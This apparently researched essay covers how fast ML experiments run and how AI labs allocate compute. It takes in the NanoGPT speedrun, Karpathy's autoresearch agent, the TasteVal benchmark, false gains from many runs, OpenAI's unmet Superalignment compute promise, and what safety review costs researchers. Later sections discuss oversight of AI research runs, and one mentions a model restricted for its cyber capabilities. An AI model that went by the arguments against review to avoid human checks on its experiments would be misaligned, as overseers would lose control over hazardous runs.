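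Some records also came from deeper ideas. The third introduced an optimizer called Muon, later used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two very large Chinese models. Muon was the only newly invented idea among the first twenty records, but after January 2025 a third of the records were based on new inventions.

Progress also got harder as good ideas became scarce, though compute stayed cheap. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record reached three minutes by January 2025 and stayed near there until July, then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds over the next three months. METR (2026) later put the cost of each further 1% improvement at very roughly $2,500 in human labour.

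The contest can't show how much of this progress came from short runs. As METR points out, the record contains only the attempts that worked, so nobody knows how many failed for each one that succeeded. There is also no similar contest with day-long runs for comparison.

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, whose 2019 recipe had warned against haste, took the idea further by having an AI agent run the experiments. In his system, autoresearch, the agent edits a model's training code and trains the model for five minutes. It keeps the change if the loss improves; otherwise, it undoes the change and tries another. VentureBeat reported that 126 experiments in one night lowered the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a two-day trial, the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy applied those 20 together to a larger model, and the time it took to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model,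 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Fortune (2026) also reported this 11% improvement and noted that the larger model was still fairly small.

About 97% of the agent's 700 experiments failed, but the exercise was still worthwhile because it took only two days. A person completing two experiments a day would need nearly a year to run that many, and few people would spend a year on an 11% speedup. The agent also ran more experiments than a colleague could sensibly review one by one.

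The five-minute limit affects what an agent finds. In a set of 83 runs, one of the changes kept, according to a partial list on the website Garry's List, was halving the batch, the amount of text the model processes before each adjustment. This allows more adjustments in five minutes, but such a change could easily help less in a week-long run. Karpathy tested the 20 changes together on a larger model, which gives some protection against this problem but doesn't show that each change helped.

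Others have had more mixed results. The AI company Prime Intellect ran coding agents on the speedrun and collected about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching through settings and combining known methods, but they struggled to come up with new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, never stopped working, but it could spend hours varying the same few hyperparameters. METR's records include a discovery by another agent, Station, which noticed that the speedrun's compiled code had been silently ignoring one of its settings. Human contestants had missed the bug for months.

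### Choosing experiments well

These examples don't separate the ability to run many experiments from the ability to choose good ones. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tried to measure the second ability on its own. A "Researcher", which may be a person or an AI model, describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the same one for every Researcher, writes the code, runs it and reports the results without commenting on them. The Researcher then decides what to try next. The Researcher has 40 hours on a single GPU to get the best score it can on a given problem, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts.

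There are eight problems, all unpublished, so that models can't have learned the answers in training. Twenty-four human experts also attempted them, with at least two on each, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as the standard. They express a model's skill as a compute multiplier:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needs to reach a score / compute the model needs to reach the same score

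If the expert takes 40 hours to reach a score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an average multiplier of 2.3. The 95% interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the low end is above the best human attempts.

Jaffe and Sherburn also counted the experiments that each Researcher proposed in an average attempt.

| Researcher | Experiments proposed | Compute multiplier |
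|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24 | 2.30 |
| Claude Opus 5.0 | 22 | 1.29 |
| Best human experts | 49 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 0.12 |
| o1 | 23 | 0.07 |
| GPT-4 | 85 | 0.03 |

GPT-4 proposed more than three times as many experiments as Opus 5.5 and got far less from them. But running fewer experiments doesn't by itself produce better research. OpenAI's o1 ran about as few as Opus 5.5 and did nearly as badly as GPT-4. It tended to find one acceptable solution and then spend its budget adjusting the settings.

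The experiment counts are hard to compare because one experiment can contain several training runs. Claude Fable 5.1, another of the models, often bundled runs together, whereas the human experts usually changed one thing at a time. A version of the test in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote and ran its own code allows a fairer comparison. The model carried out roughly three times as many training runs as it did when it worked through the separate coder, but its multiplier was about the same (0.80 against 0.84). It also scored its work about half as often, so the extra runs may have been less informative.

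More thinking between runs may have helped. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working while each experiment ran, until it had written at least 200,000 tokens (pieces of words) or the experiment had finished. It proposed about the same number of experiments and became about 1.4 times as efficient, although the interval of 0.86 to 2.18 includes no improvement. In these runs, the model often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. Karpathy also recommends making predictions in his recipe.

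Cycle time still matters. In TasteVal the Researcher runs one experiment at a time, and Jaffe and Sherburn observe that a longer run gives it more rounds of learning from results, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round. This fits Dean's view that running many experiments in parallel is a poor substitute for getting answers quickly. Shorter experiments help by giving researchers more chances to learn something and act on it, but only if they change their plans in response to the results.

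The test also suits fast feedback unusually well, because scoring normally takes under ten minutes and has little noise. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method, so models had to invent their own measure of progress, as researchers usually do. The multipliers of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, though four problems are too few to be sure of the size of the drop.

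TasteVal also gives models the question, and they seem weaker at choosing one themselves. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared models' research proposals with the papers that scientists went on to publish. The models matched human communities in broad directions but fell far behind in the concrete approaches they proposed.

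### Has pace outrun rigor?

*Winner's Curse?* (Sculley, Snoek and colleagues, 2018) argued that empirical progress in machine learning had outpaced improvements in empirical rigor, and that this had sometimes slowed the field down. The title comes from auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, a method may top a leaderboard because it had the luckiest run or the most tuning.

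Studies from the time that retuned existing models gave this worry some support. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (2018), by Gábor Melis, Chris Dyer and Phil Blunsom, used an automatic search to tune the LSTM, a type of network dating from 1997, as thoroughly as several newer designs, and found that the LSTM beat them. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2018), by Mario Lucic and colleagues, compared variants of GANs, the image generators that Salimans and Goodfellow worked on at OpenAI. It found that most variants reached similar scores with enough tuning and restarts, and that none of those tested was consistently better than a version from the original 2014 paper.

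This did not require cheating. A researcher with a new method tries dozens of settings to get it working, while the older method gets its published settings or an afternoon of tuning. Quick experiments make this imbalance easier to create, since dozens of attempts may take only a day, but they also make it easy to correct, as Melis and Lucic showed. The main obstacle is that researchers have little reason to improve a rival's score.

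The problem hasn't gone away. When Wen, Hall, Ma and Liang compared optimizers in 2025, published papers were claiming that new ones trained models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the standard choice. After they tuned each optimizer separately, many of the gains were smaller than claimed. The gains also shrank as models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters the best optimizer was only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. Muon, the speedrun's best-known product, was among the fastest optimizers tested. The contest had therefore found a real improvement, but the speedup on a small model was a poor guide to the speedup on a larger one.

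### The best of a hundred useless changes

Even with perfectly fair tuning, trying many things creates a statistical problem. Suppose a team tests 100 changes to a model, and none of them does anything. Each change gets one run. Luck in the random seed moves the score up or down with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and the team knows the unmodified model's average score exactly. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

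The best of 100 random draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The team's best change will therefore seem to improve the model by about 2.5 points, on average, even though it does nothing. There is a 90% chance that at least one change will seem to beat the unmodified model by 2 points or more. With 10 changes, the best would look about 1.5 points better, and with 1,000, about 3.2, so faster experimentation increases this false gain. A standard deviation of one point is plausible because Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 2 points between runs of their billion-parameter models that differed only in the seed.

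The simplest remedy is to rerun the best-scoring change with a new seed and use only the new result. If the change does nothing, its expected gain in the new run is zero, and the chance that it repeats a two-point lead is about 2%. If the team instead averages the original lucky run with four new ones, half a point of false improvement remains.

Another remedy is to run every change several times from the start. The average of four runs is half as noisy as a single run, so the best of 100 useless changes looks only 1.25 points better. But this takes four times as much compute, most of it spent on bad ideas. It takes less compute to run each change once, pick the ten best, and give only those ten four fresh runs each.

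Suppose one of the 100 changes really improves the model by 1 point, and each run takes five minutes on one GPU, as in autoresearch.

| Plan | Runs | Time | Chance of choosing the real improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run each, take the best | 100 | 8 h 20 min | 8% |
| One run each, then four fresh runs for the top ten | 140 | 11 h 40 min | 26% |
| Four runs each, take the best average | 400 | 33 h 20 min | 32% |

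The plan with a shortlist gets most of the benefit of four runs each in about a third of the time. It adds 3 hours 20 minutes to the quickest plan, or much less with more GPUs, because the 40 confirmation runs are independent and can all run at the same time. It still misses the real improvement about three times in four, mostly because that improvement scores too low by chance in its first run to reach the shortlist. An effect no bigger than the noise is hard to find, but a change worth 3 points would rank first on the single-run list about two times in three.

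The problem is slightly different in Autoresearch, because the agent compares each change with the best model so far. A lucky score is harder for later changes to beat, which limits the number of flukes. If an agent tried 700 useless changes and kept each one that beat the best score so far, it would keep about six on average. Karpathy's agent kept about 20, and together they worked on a larger model, so luck can't explain the whole result. But some of the 20 may well contribute nothing. One five-minute run per change isn't enough to show that every change the agent kept had helped, or that it was right to discard all the others, though Garry's List claimed both in the caption to its chart of the 83 runs.

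Experienced researchers guard against this without doing the calculation. In the TasteVal attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human experts used their first experiment to measure how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Fable 5.1 got more out of its compute on average than they did, but it rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

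## Who decides which experiments get compute?

Doing forty confirmation runs at once takes forty GPUs, and everyone in a laboratory shares the same pool, so how many a researcher gets depends on other people. Researchers largely choose their own small experiments, but someone more senior decides on the large ones. Most research advice nonetheless treats the choice of experiment as the researcher's own. Researchers may resent particular decisions about compute, but they generally accept that somebody has to make them, which makes compute allocation a useful comparison for safety review.

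### Quotas, queues and budgets

A laboratory can allocate its processors in several ways, and most large laboratories probably combine them. The simplest is a personal quota, which limits how many GPUs one person can use at a time. With a hypothetical quota of eight GPUs, and runs that each take one GPU half an hour, a researcher can complete 128 runs in an eight-hour day without telling anyone what they are for.

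When people want more GPUs than are free, the scheduling software starts high-priority jobs first. Some systems also stop a low-priority job partway through to make room for an urgent one. Researchers can submit more or less what they like at low priority, but they can't rely on getting the result by a particular day.

A team budget gives a group a share of the laboratory's compute for a fixed period, and the group's manager divides it up. Researchers then have to persuade the manager, who usually knows their work. The laboratory's leaders decide on runs too big for any team's budget, since these will delay other teams' projects.

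Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that OpenAI reassessed its compute budgets every quarter. Researchers who started something new between budget meetings could request "flex" compute, meaning GPUs beyond what the budget allowed, and executives could refuse these requests.

### Ranking 300 projects

In Core Memory's podcast interview *How OpenAI Shapes Its Research And What's Next* (2025), Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that every one to two months he and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, go through a spreadsheet of about 300 projects, try to understand each one, and rank them all. OpenAI had about 500 research staff at the time, and Chen wanted the ranking to show them the company's priorities, partly "through the way that we allocate compute". He found it hardest to tell people that OpenAI couldn't fund their project for now. He also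 said that people get "very creative" in trying to make backroom deals for GPUs.

Two people can't examine 300 projects closely. If they set aside two eight-hour days (an invented figure), they would have about three minutes per project. Presumably they spend much longer on the biggest ones and rely on managers for the rest. Jeff Dean described the same problem at Google in an interview with Patel, *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*. Dean joined when the company had about 25 employees and could keep track of everyone. As a company grows, he said, you eventually get an email announcing the launch of "Project Platypus" and have no idea what it is. His solution was to know enough people that he could find someone who did.

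By June 2026, OpenAI's leaders were concentrating on fewer decisions. Chen said in Latent Space's *OpenAI’s Research Playbook* (2026) that the company had become somewhat more directive about compute. OpenAI has separate research divisions for pre-training (the stage in which a model acquires broad knowledge), reinforcement learning, and alignment and post-training. Leaders choose perhaps three to five bets from each division and give them large blocks of compute. Managers also get flexible pools of compute, which they can use to support ideas they believe in or to adjust the leaders' allocations. Chen doesn't like to micromanage these managers, and says that many got their jobs by doing the best research.

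Ideas also come from individual researchers. Calvin French-Owen, who co-founded the software company Segment, left OpenAI in 2025 after just over a year and described it as very bottom-up. Willison (2025), in *Reflections on OpenAI*, quotes him explaining that most ideas for improving large models begin as small-scale experiments, and that researchers add the promising ones to a bigger run. Chen likewise told Latent Space that some core parts of OpenAI's research plan began with one researcher's conviction and "cold hard evidence". Small experiments therefore also give researchers the evidence they need to ask for more compute.

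Funding only what researchers already agree on may not suit every idea. OpenAI's work on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, led to o1 in 2024. Chen recalled that colleagues asked why the company should try something else when it already had "a machine that works", and that leaders had to do a lot of steering to get everyone behind the new approach. A laboratory that waited for agreement might have started later.

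### How much goes to experiments

Chen also told Core Memory that OpenAI uses more compute for exploration than for training the final model. An outside estimate supports this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on final training runs for the models it released.

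Epoch AI took the total from news reports about documents OpenAI had shown investors. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost amortized (spread in the accounts) over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which implies that OpenAI used $2 billion of research compute in 2024. Epoch AI combined the training and research figures because outsiders don't know how OpenAI separates them. It left out a further $1.8 billion for inference (running finished models).

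To estimate the cost of the final runs, Epoch AI looked at models that OpenAI released or announced between early 2024 and early 2025. The most expensive was probably GPT-4.5, whose cost Epoch AI calculated as

cost = number of GPUs × hours of training × price per GPU hour

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs (Nvidia H100s) | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days of training | 90 | 165 |
| Price per GPU hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |

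Values near the middle of these ranges give a cost of $400 million to $500 million, so GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of the total. For the other models, Epoch AI estimated the number of arithmetic operations in training and converted it into dollars.

The individual inputs are very uncertain, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them. GPT-4.5 cost about $130 million if all three low estimates are right and about $1.2 billion if all three high ones are, still less than a quarter of the $5 billion. The guess about amortization matters even less. If OpenAI used only $1 billion of research compute in 2024, final runs made up 12.5% of the total, and if it used $3 billion, about 8%. A more serious weakness is that the investor documents date from September 2024, so they include projections for the end of the year.

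Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research and development compute when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applied a similar method to both companies, which provides a check on the earlier result.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
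| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

Denain and Wu expected companies trailing the frontier to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs, because they can copy what works and skip some experiments. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle it.

The remaining 90% of OpenAI's spending paid for quick experiments, but also for large trial runs, generating synthetic training data, and training models that OpenAI never released. The experiments' share of the actual computing was probably smaller than their share of the spending, since GPUs sit idle more often between short jobs than during one long run. Still, a reviewer who looked only at the final runs of released models would miss most of the spending on research.

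### Compute per researcher

Companies use compute to recruit researchers because it determines what they can try. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals for a new AI laboratory. According to Windows Central, he said that recruits to other parts of Meta used to ask how large their role would be, whereas AI researchers wanted "the least number of people reporting to me and the most GPUs". He advertised Meta as having the most compute per researcher. He had an obvious reason to make that claim, but it would make little sense as a pitch if researchers didn't care about compute.

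A recruit can't tell from the average number of GPUs per researcher how much compute they will control. For example, a hypothetical company with 100,000 GPUs and 500 researchers has 200 GPUs per researcher. If its leaders reserve 90% of the GPUs for a few large projects, each researcher has 20 to use freely.

Reputation can also give researchers more freedom to choose what they work on. Dean told Patel about a Google team that won a translation contest in the 2000s with a system that took 12 hours to translate a sentence. Dean asked the team's leader when it would launch and learned that it was far too slow. He then spent two or three months with the team and designed a version that kept its data in the memory of 200 machines and translated a sentence in about a tenth of a second. By his account, he saw a problem and started working on it. A new employee would probably have found that harder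 to do.

In the same interview, Noam Shazeer, who leads Google's Gemini models with Dean and others, recalled a saying he attributed to Google's co-founder Larry Page, that the company's biggest cost was opportunity cost. Shazeer was talking about chip design, but the saying also explains why laboratories ration compute they have already paid for, since a GPU running one experiment isn't available for a better one.

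Many everyday uses of AI cost too little for it to matter much who allocates the compute. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August OpenAI's median researcher was using over $600 of compute a day to run AI agents. If 500 researchers each used $600 a day for 250 working days, the total would be $75 million a year, though the true figure is probably higher because heavy users raise the average. Epoch AI put OpenAI's projected research and development compute for 2025 at about $9 billion, so even several times $75 million would be a small part of the budget. Leaders therefore have little financial reason to ask what any one researcher's agents are doing.

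### The fifth that OpenAI promised to Superalignment

Leaders can speed up a project by giving it compute or hold it back by refusing. The best-known complaint about being denied compute came from a safety team. In July 2023, OpenAI formed the Superalignment team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* said the company was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

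OpenAI disbanded the team, then about 25 people, in May 2024 after both leaders resigned. About half a dozen people familiar with its work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20%. Executives routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. The team published some research, including experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one of Kahn's sources said the shortage had blocked its more ambitious ideas. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

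William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, later told a Senate committee that the team's leaders and many of its key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed (Saunders, 2024). In 2026, Tech Brew summarized a New Yorker investigation which reported that the team received around 1–2% of OpenAI's compute, on its oldest hardware. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some of these accounts may come from the same people, but Leike and Saunders both spoke under their own names.

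OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. In a 2024 letter published by the Office of Senator Brian Schatz, a group of senators asked what OpenAI was doing to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research, and what the percentage was if not 20%. According to NDTV, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied that the company still upheld the commitment over multiple years, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that it applied to "safety efforts across the entire company".

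The original announcement partly supports this reading. OpenAI promised the compute to the problem of aligning superintelligence rather than to one team, and expected many teams to contribute. But it called the new team its "chief basic research bet" and described the company's work on making current products such as ChatGPT safer as separate. Altman's version therefore covers considerably more work than the announcement did, which makes the promise easier to keep.

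The promise was also vague about timing. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023 and used 300 over the following year. It would owe the team 20 units over four years, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the team got 1–2% of the 100 units, it received at most 2 of those 5, but if it got 1–2% of the 300, it received 3 to 6 and could have been on schedule.

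So the reported 1–2% doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the literal promise. But a four-year total was of little use to a team that lasted less than a year and had its requests refused. OpenAI set its budgets by the quarter, and nobody had turned the 20% into a quarterly amount.

Kahn's sources also said Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to argue successfully for its share. Most of them thought the team's problems worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and Altman soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. On either account, the team's compute seems to have depended more on support among executives than on the public commitment.

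### Could the compute decision include a safety question?

Researchers accept that someone has to approve large requests for compute, because a GPU running one job isn't available for another. A refusal doesn't necessarily mean that the researcher is careless or the experiment is dangerous, and leaders may fund the project when they next rank proposals. Chen told Latent Space that allocation is also a chance to ask whether compute and people are going to the highest priorities.

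Safety questions would be fairly easy to add at this point. Leaders could ask what a new model might be able to do, which tools and networks it could reach, and who would stop the run if something went wrong. Large runs take weeks to prepare anyway, so answering these questions need not delay them much, and the leaders have the authority to refuse a run. OpenAI moved in this direction in 2026 by introducing safety cases for large runs.

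How much this would catch depends on whether the most expensive runs are also the most hazardous. Suppose a laboratory carries out 10,000 runs in a month, and that it reviews every run over 1,000 GPU hours. (The numbers are invented, but real clusters also have many small jobs and a few that use most of the compute.)

| Size | Runs | GPU hours per run | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 9,900 | 10 | 6% |
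| Medium | 90 | 5,000 | 29% |
| Large | 10 | 100,000 | 65% |

The laboratory would review only 100 of its 10,000 runs, but those runs would account for 94% of its compute. Review would cover 94% of the hazard if hazard rose in proportion to compute, but it would miss 99% of hazardous runs if they were spread evenly across all 10,000.

Large training runs deserve special attention because they produce the most capable models, and nobody knows beforehand exactly what those models will be able to do. Once such a model exists, though, testing it or changing its behaviour with a little further training can be cheap, because the cost of an experiment doesn't include what the laboratory has already spent on the model. A half-hour test of a frontier model may cost about as much as a much longer run on a small, harmless one.

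Leaders also approve projects rather than individual runs. A team that iterates quickly may change its plans many times in the one or two months between rankings. Managers can move compute between projects, and the backroom deals that Chen mentioned could put GPUs to uses that no leader has considered. This does little harm when the only concern is scarcity, since someone in the laboratory still benefits from the GPUs. It is a bigger problem if leaders based their approval on what the team said it would do.

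Ranking is also a poor way to judge safety, because leaders compare projects with one another and approve as many as the available compute allows. A dangerous experiment could rank near the top if it had a good chance of producing a breakthrough. If the laboratory doubled its GPUs, projects further down the list would also be approved, though they would be no safer than before. A safety reviewer has to be able to reject the top-ranked project even when GPUs are idle. Leaders who are also responsible for research results will find this difficult, and the Superalignment team's experience suggests that they can neglect safety work even when there is no dangerous experiment they want to run.

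A laboratory can instead restrict work on a particular model, whatever the price of the run. On 7 August 2026, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI limited work on it to higher-security environments. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, the GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% over the following week, while the allocation to other classes rose by 17.2%.

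## What does review cost researchers, and why do they resist it?

Lab leaders usually decide on compute for a whole project at once, so even a slow decision interrupts researchers only occasionally. A safety review before every experiment would interrupt them far more often. It would most slow down people who run short experiments, because the wait would be longer relative to the experiment itself.

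### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose a researcher works H hours a week, each experiment takes t hours to run and analyse, and a reviewer takes r hours to approve it. If the researcher does one experiment at a time and nothing useful while waiting, the number of iteration cycles completed in a week is

H / (t + r)

Without review, a researcher running two-hour experiments completes 20 in a 40-hour week (these numbers, like those in all the calculations that follow, are invented). If each experiment first has to wait eight working hours for review, the number falls to 40 / (2 + 8), or 4. The same wait before an 80-hour run increases the total time by only 10%, to 88 hours.

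The share of cycles that a researcher keeps is t / (t + r), which makes it easy to compare other cases.

| Length of experiment | 10-minute wait | 1-hour wait | 8-hour wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33% | 8% | 1% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 67% | 20% |
| 80 hours | 99.8% | 99% | 91% |

A laboratory that reviews everything on the same timetable puts nearly all of the burden on people running short experiments. Two colleagues can therefore disagree completely about the same review process and both be right about their own work.

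The formula overstates the loss for researchers who can work on something else while an experiment is waiting. If each experiment needs two hours of attention and eight hours of waiting, a researcher with five separate lines of work can rotate among them and complete 20 experiments a week again. But each line still advances by only four experiments a week, so the researcher learns about any particular question a fifth as fast as before. This is why Dean rated parallel runs as merely "tolerable".

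Asking for approval in batches also helps. If one request covers ten experiments, the researcher waits eight hours once and then works for 20, which comes to about 14 experiments a week. But the researcher has to choose all ten before seeing the first result. If the fourth shows that the other six are pointless, the researcher can either run them anyway or submit a new plan and wait again. Batching therefore works well for trying ten learning rates but poorly for exploration, the stage at which Nanda thinks speed matters most.

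### Why a half-hour review can take a day

Most of the wait for a busy reviewer is time in the queue. Suppose one reviewer needs half an hour on average for each request, and so can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. If 15 requests arrive each day, the average researcher would wait a full day for an answer, even though the reviewer has a little time to spare.

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard formula for this situation. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from sending a request to getting a decision is

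W = s / (1 − ρ)

where s is the average length of a review and ρ is the fraction of the reviewer's time that reviews take up.

| Requests per day | Reviewer's load (ρ) | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 1 hour |
| 12 | 75% | 2 hours |
| 14 | 87.5% | 4 hours |
| 15 | about 94% | 8 hours |
| 15.5 | about 97% | 16 hours |

The queue lengthens so sharply because a reviewer can't save up spare time. If no requests arrive for an hour in the morning, the reviewer can't use that hour on the six that arrive together after lunch, and the backlog lasts until the next quiet spell. Quiet spells are rare near full load. One extra request every two days, the difference between the last two rows, doubles the average wait.

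At 16 requests a day, the formula gives no finite answer. In practice, the queue would eventually stop growing because researchers who are waiting for decisions don't send new requests, but by then they are working at the reviewer's pace. Four researchers who each run 20 short experiments a week are enough to generate 16 requests a day.

Adding a second reviewer to the same queue would cut the average turnaround at 15 requests a day from eight hours to about 38 minutes. Each reviewer would then be idle for slightly more than half the day, which a manager could mistake for overstaffing. A laboratory that keeps its reviewers fully occupied will have slow reviews however hard they work, and its researchers will probably blame review itself for delays that are partly due to staffing decisions.

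### When the rest of the work speeds up

A fixed wait for review becomes a bigger obstacle as the rest of the research gets faster. The best evidence on the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data, including benchmark scores, training compute and staff numbers. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

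Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

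In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that individual researchers must have sped up by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from more training compute as well as better algorithms, so if AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have made algorithms improve perhaps two to three times as fast. In a simple model where researchers' labour and the compute for their experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so this would take four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times because good ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally report a speedup of about twelve times.

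Cotra compares this to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. A reviewer outside the bubble who takes one working day to answer would delay the researcher by the equivalent of two working weeks. If AI cut the two-hour experiment to twelve minutes, the researcher could do 200 a week without review. With the eight-hour wait for review, the total would rise only from 4 to about 4.9. This example exaggerates the effect, since AI speeds up coding and analysis much more than it speeds up the chips that run the experiment, but it shows that most of the remaining delay would come from review. Commenters on a post by METR's Thomas Kwa discussed the same limit in software. If half of the work used to be something other than coding, and that half can't go any faster, better coding can at most double the output.

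Review slows research most when agents run the experiments themselves. A person who spent half an hour reviewing each of the 700 or so experiments in Karpathy's two-day autoresearch trial would need 350 hours, or almost nine working weeks. Even if a reviewer answered within ten minutes, day and night, the agent could run only about a third as many experiments in the same two days. People can still approve in general what such an agent may do, but they can't usefully approve each step.

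Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Requiring human approval for every experiment would create one. Some people might welcome the slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects the acceleration to end badly and mentions stopping the laboratories as a way out. But reviewing every experiment would be a poor way to slow AI down, because it would hold back thousands of harmless small tests and barely delay the largest runs.

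### What software companies found

Software companies have decades of experience with this problem, because changing a running system can break it. Many have a change advisory board, a group outside the development team that approves changes before they reach users. DORA, a research programme on software delivery, surveys people in the industry about how their teams work and perform, then looks for practices that are associated with good results.

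In *Accelerate*, Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim analysed the surveys from 2014 to 2017. Teams that needed outside approval took longer to deliver changes, released them less often and recovered from failures more slowly than other teams, but about the same share of their changes failed. Octopus Deploy, which quotes the book in *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, sells software for releasing changes and so has an interest in the conclusion. However, DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports similar results from the 2019 survey, including no evidence that formal outside review was associated with fewer failures.

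DORA's explanation is that slow approval leads teams to save up changes and release them together. Large releases are more likely to go wrong, and their failures affect more of the system. The 2019 data supported this explanation, which implies that heavy approval may even increase failures. DORA recommends that a teammate review each change, with automated tests to catch what the teammate misses.

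Evidence from financial firms supports the same conclusion. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a British regulator's finding that change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and that some boards rejected none in 2019. The regulator doubted that such boards provide much assurance. But the high approval rate may mean that the boards approved changes with little scrutiny, or that teams prepared carefully because they knew a board would review their work.

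Approval boards may also reduce failures even though the surveys found no link between the two. DORA observes that organisations often add approvals after they have had problems. If the companies with the most fragile systems set up boards, and the boards then bring their failure rate down to the average, a survey will show no difference between companies with and without boards, even though the boards worked. To rule this out, someone would have to follow the same teams before and after a change in the rules, or assign the rules at random.

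Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports a more favourable result, also from survey research. Companies that managed changes effectively had much higher system availability, one of the strongest correlations in the study. Sending every change to a board, whatever its risk, had no such benefit. DORA and Forrester therefore agree that giving every change the same heavy review doesn't work.

An AI laboratory can rely on this research's findings about delay, because queues and batches behave the same way whether people are waiting to release software or to start a training run. The finding about failures transfers less well. A software team can usually restore the old version after a bad change, and one of DORA's standard measures is how quickly it does so. An AI laboratory cannot undo the theft of a model's parameters, or the damage done when a model uses an internet connection to attack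 another organisation's systems.

The surveys also count failures without measuring how much each one costs. Suppose a company makes 10,000 changes over ten years and 1,000 of them fail. Of these failures, 999 cost $1,000 each to fix, and one costs $10 million. A board that prevented only the expensive failure would eliminate about 91% of the losses, but the failure rate would fall only from 10% to 9.99%, a change no questionnaire would detect. Most people who want safety review in AI laboratories are worried about rare, expensive failures like this one, and DORA's data provides almost no evidence about them.

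### Testing the researchers' objections

Researchers are right to complain about delays to short experiments, but mostly wrong about long ones. They also have reason to complain when delays are unpredictable. DORA found that teams did better when people understood the approval process and were confident of getting through it in good time, even if the process stayed the same. A researcher who knows that an answer will come by 4 p.m. can plan an overnight run around it, but planning is much harder when the answer could come at any time over the next few days.

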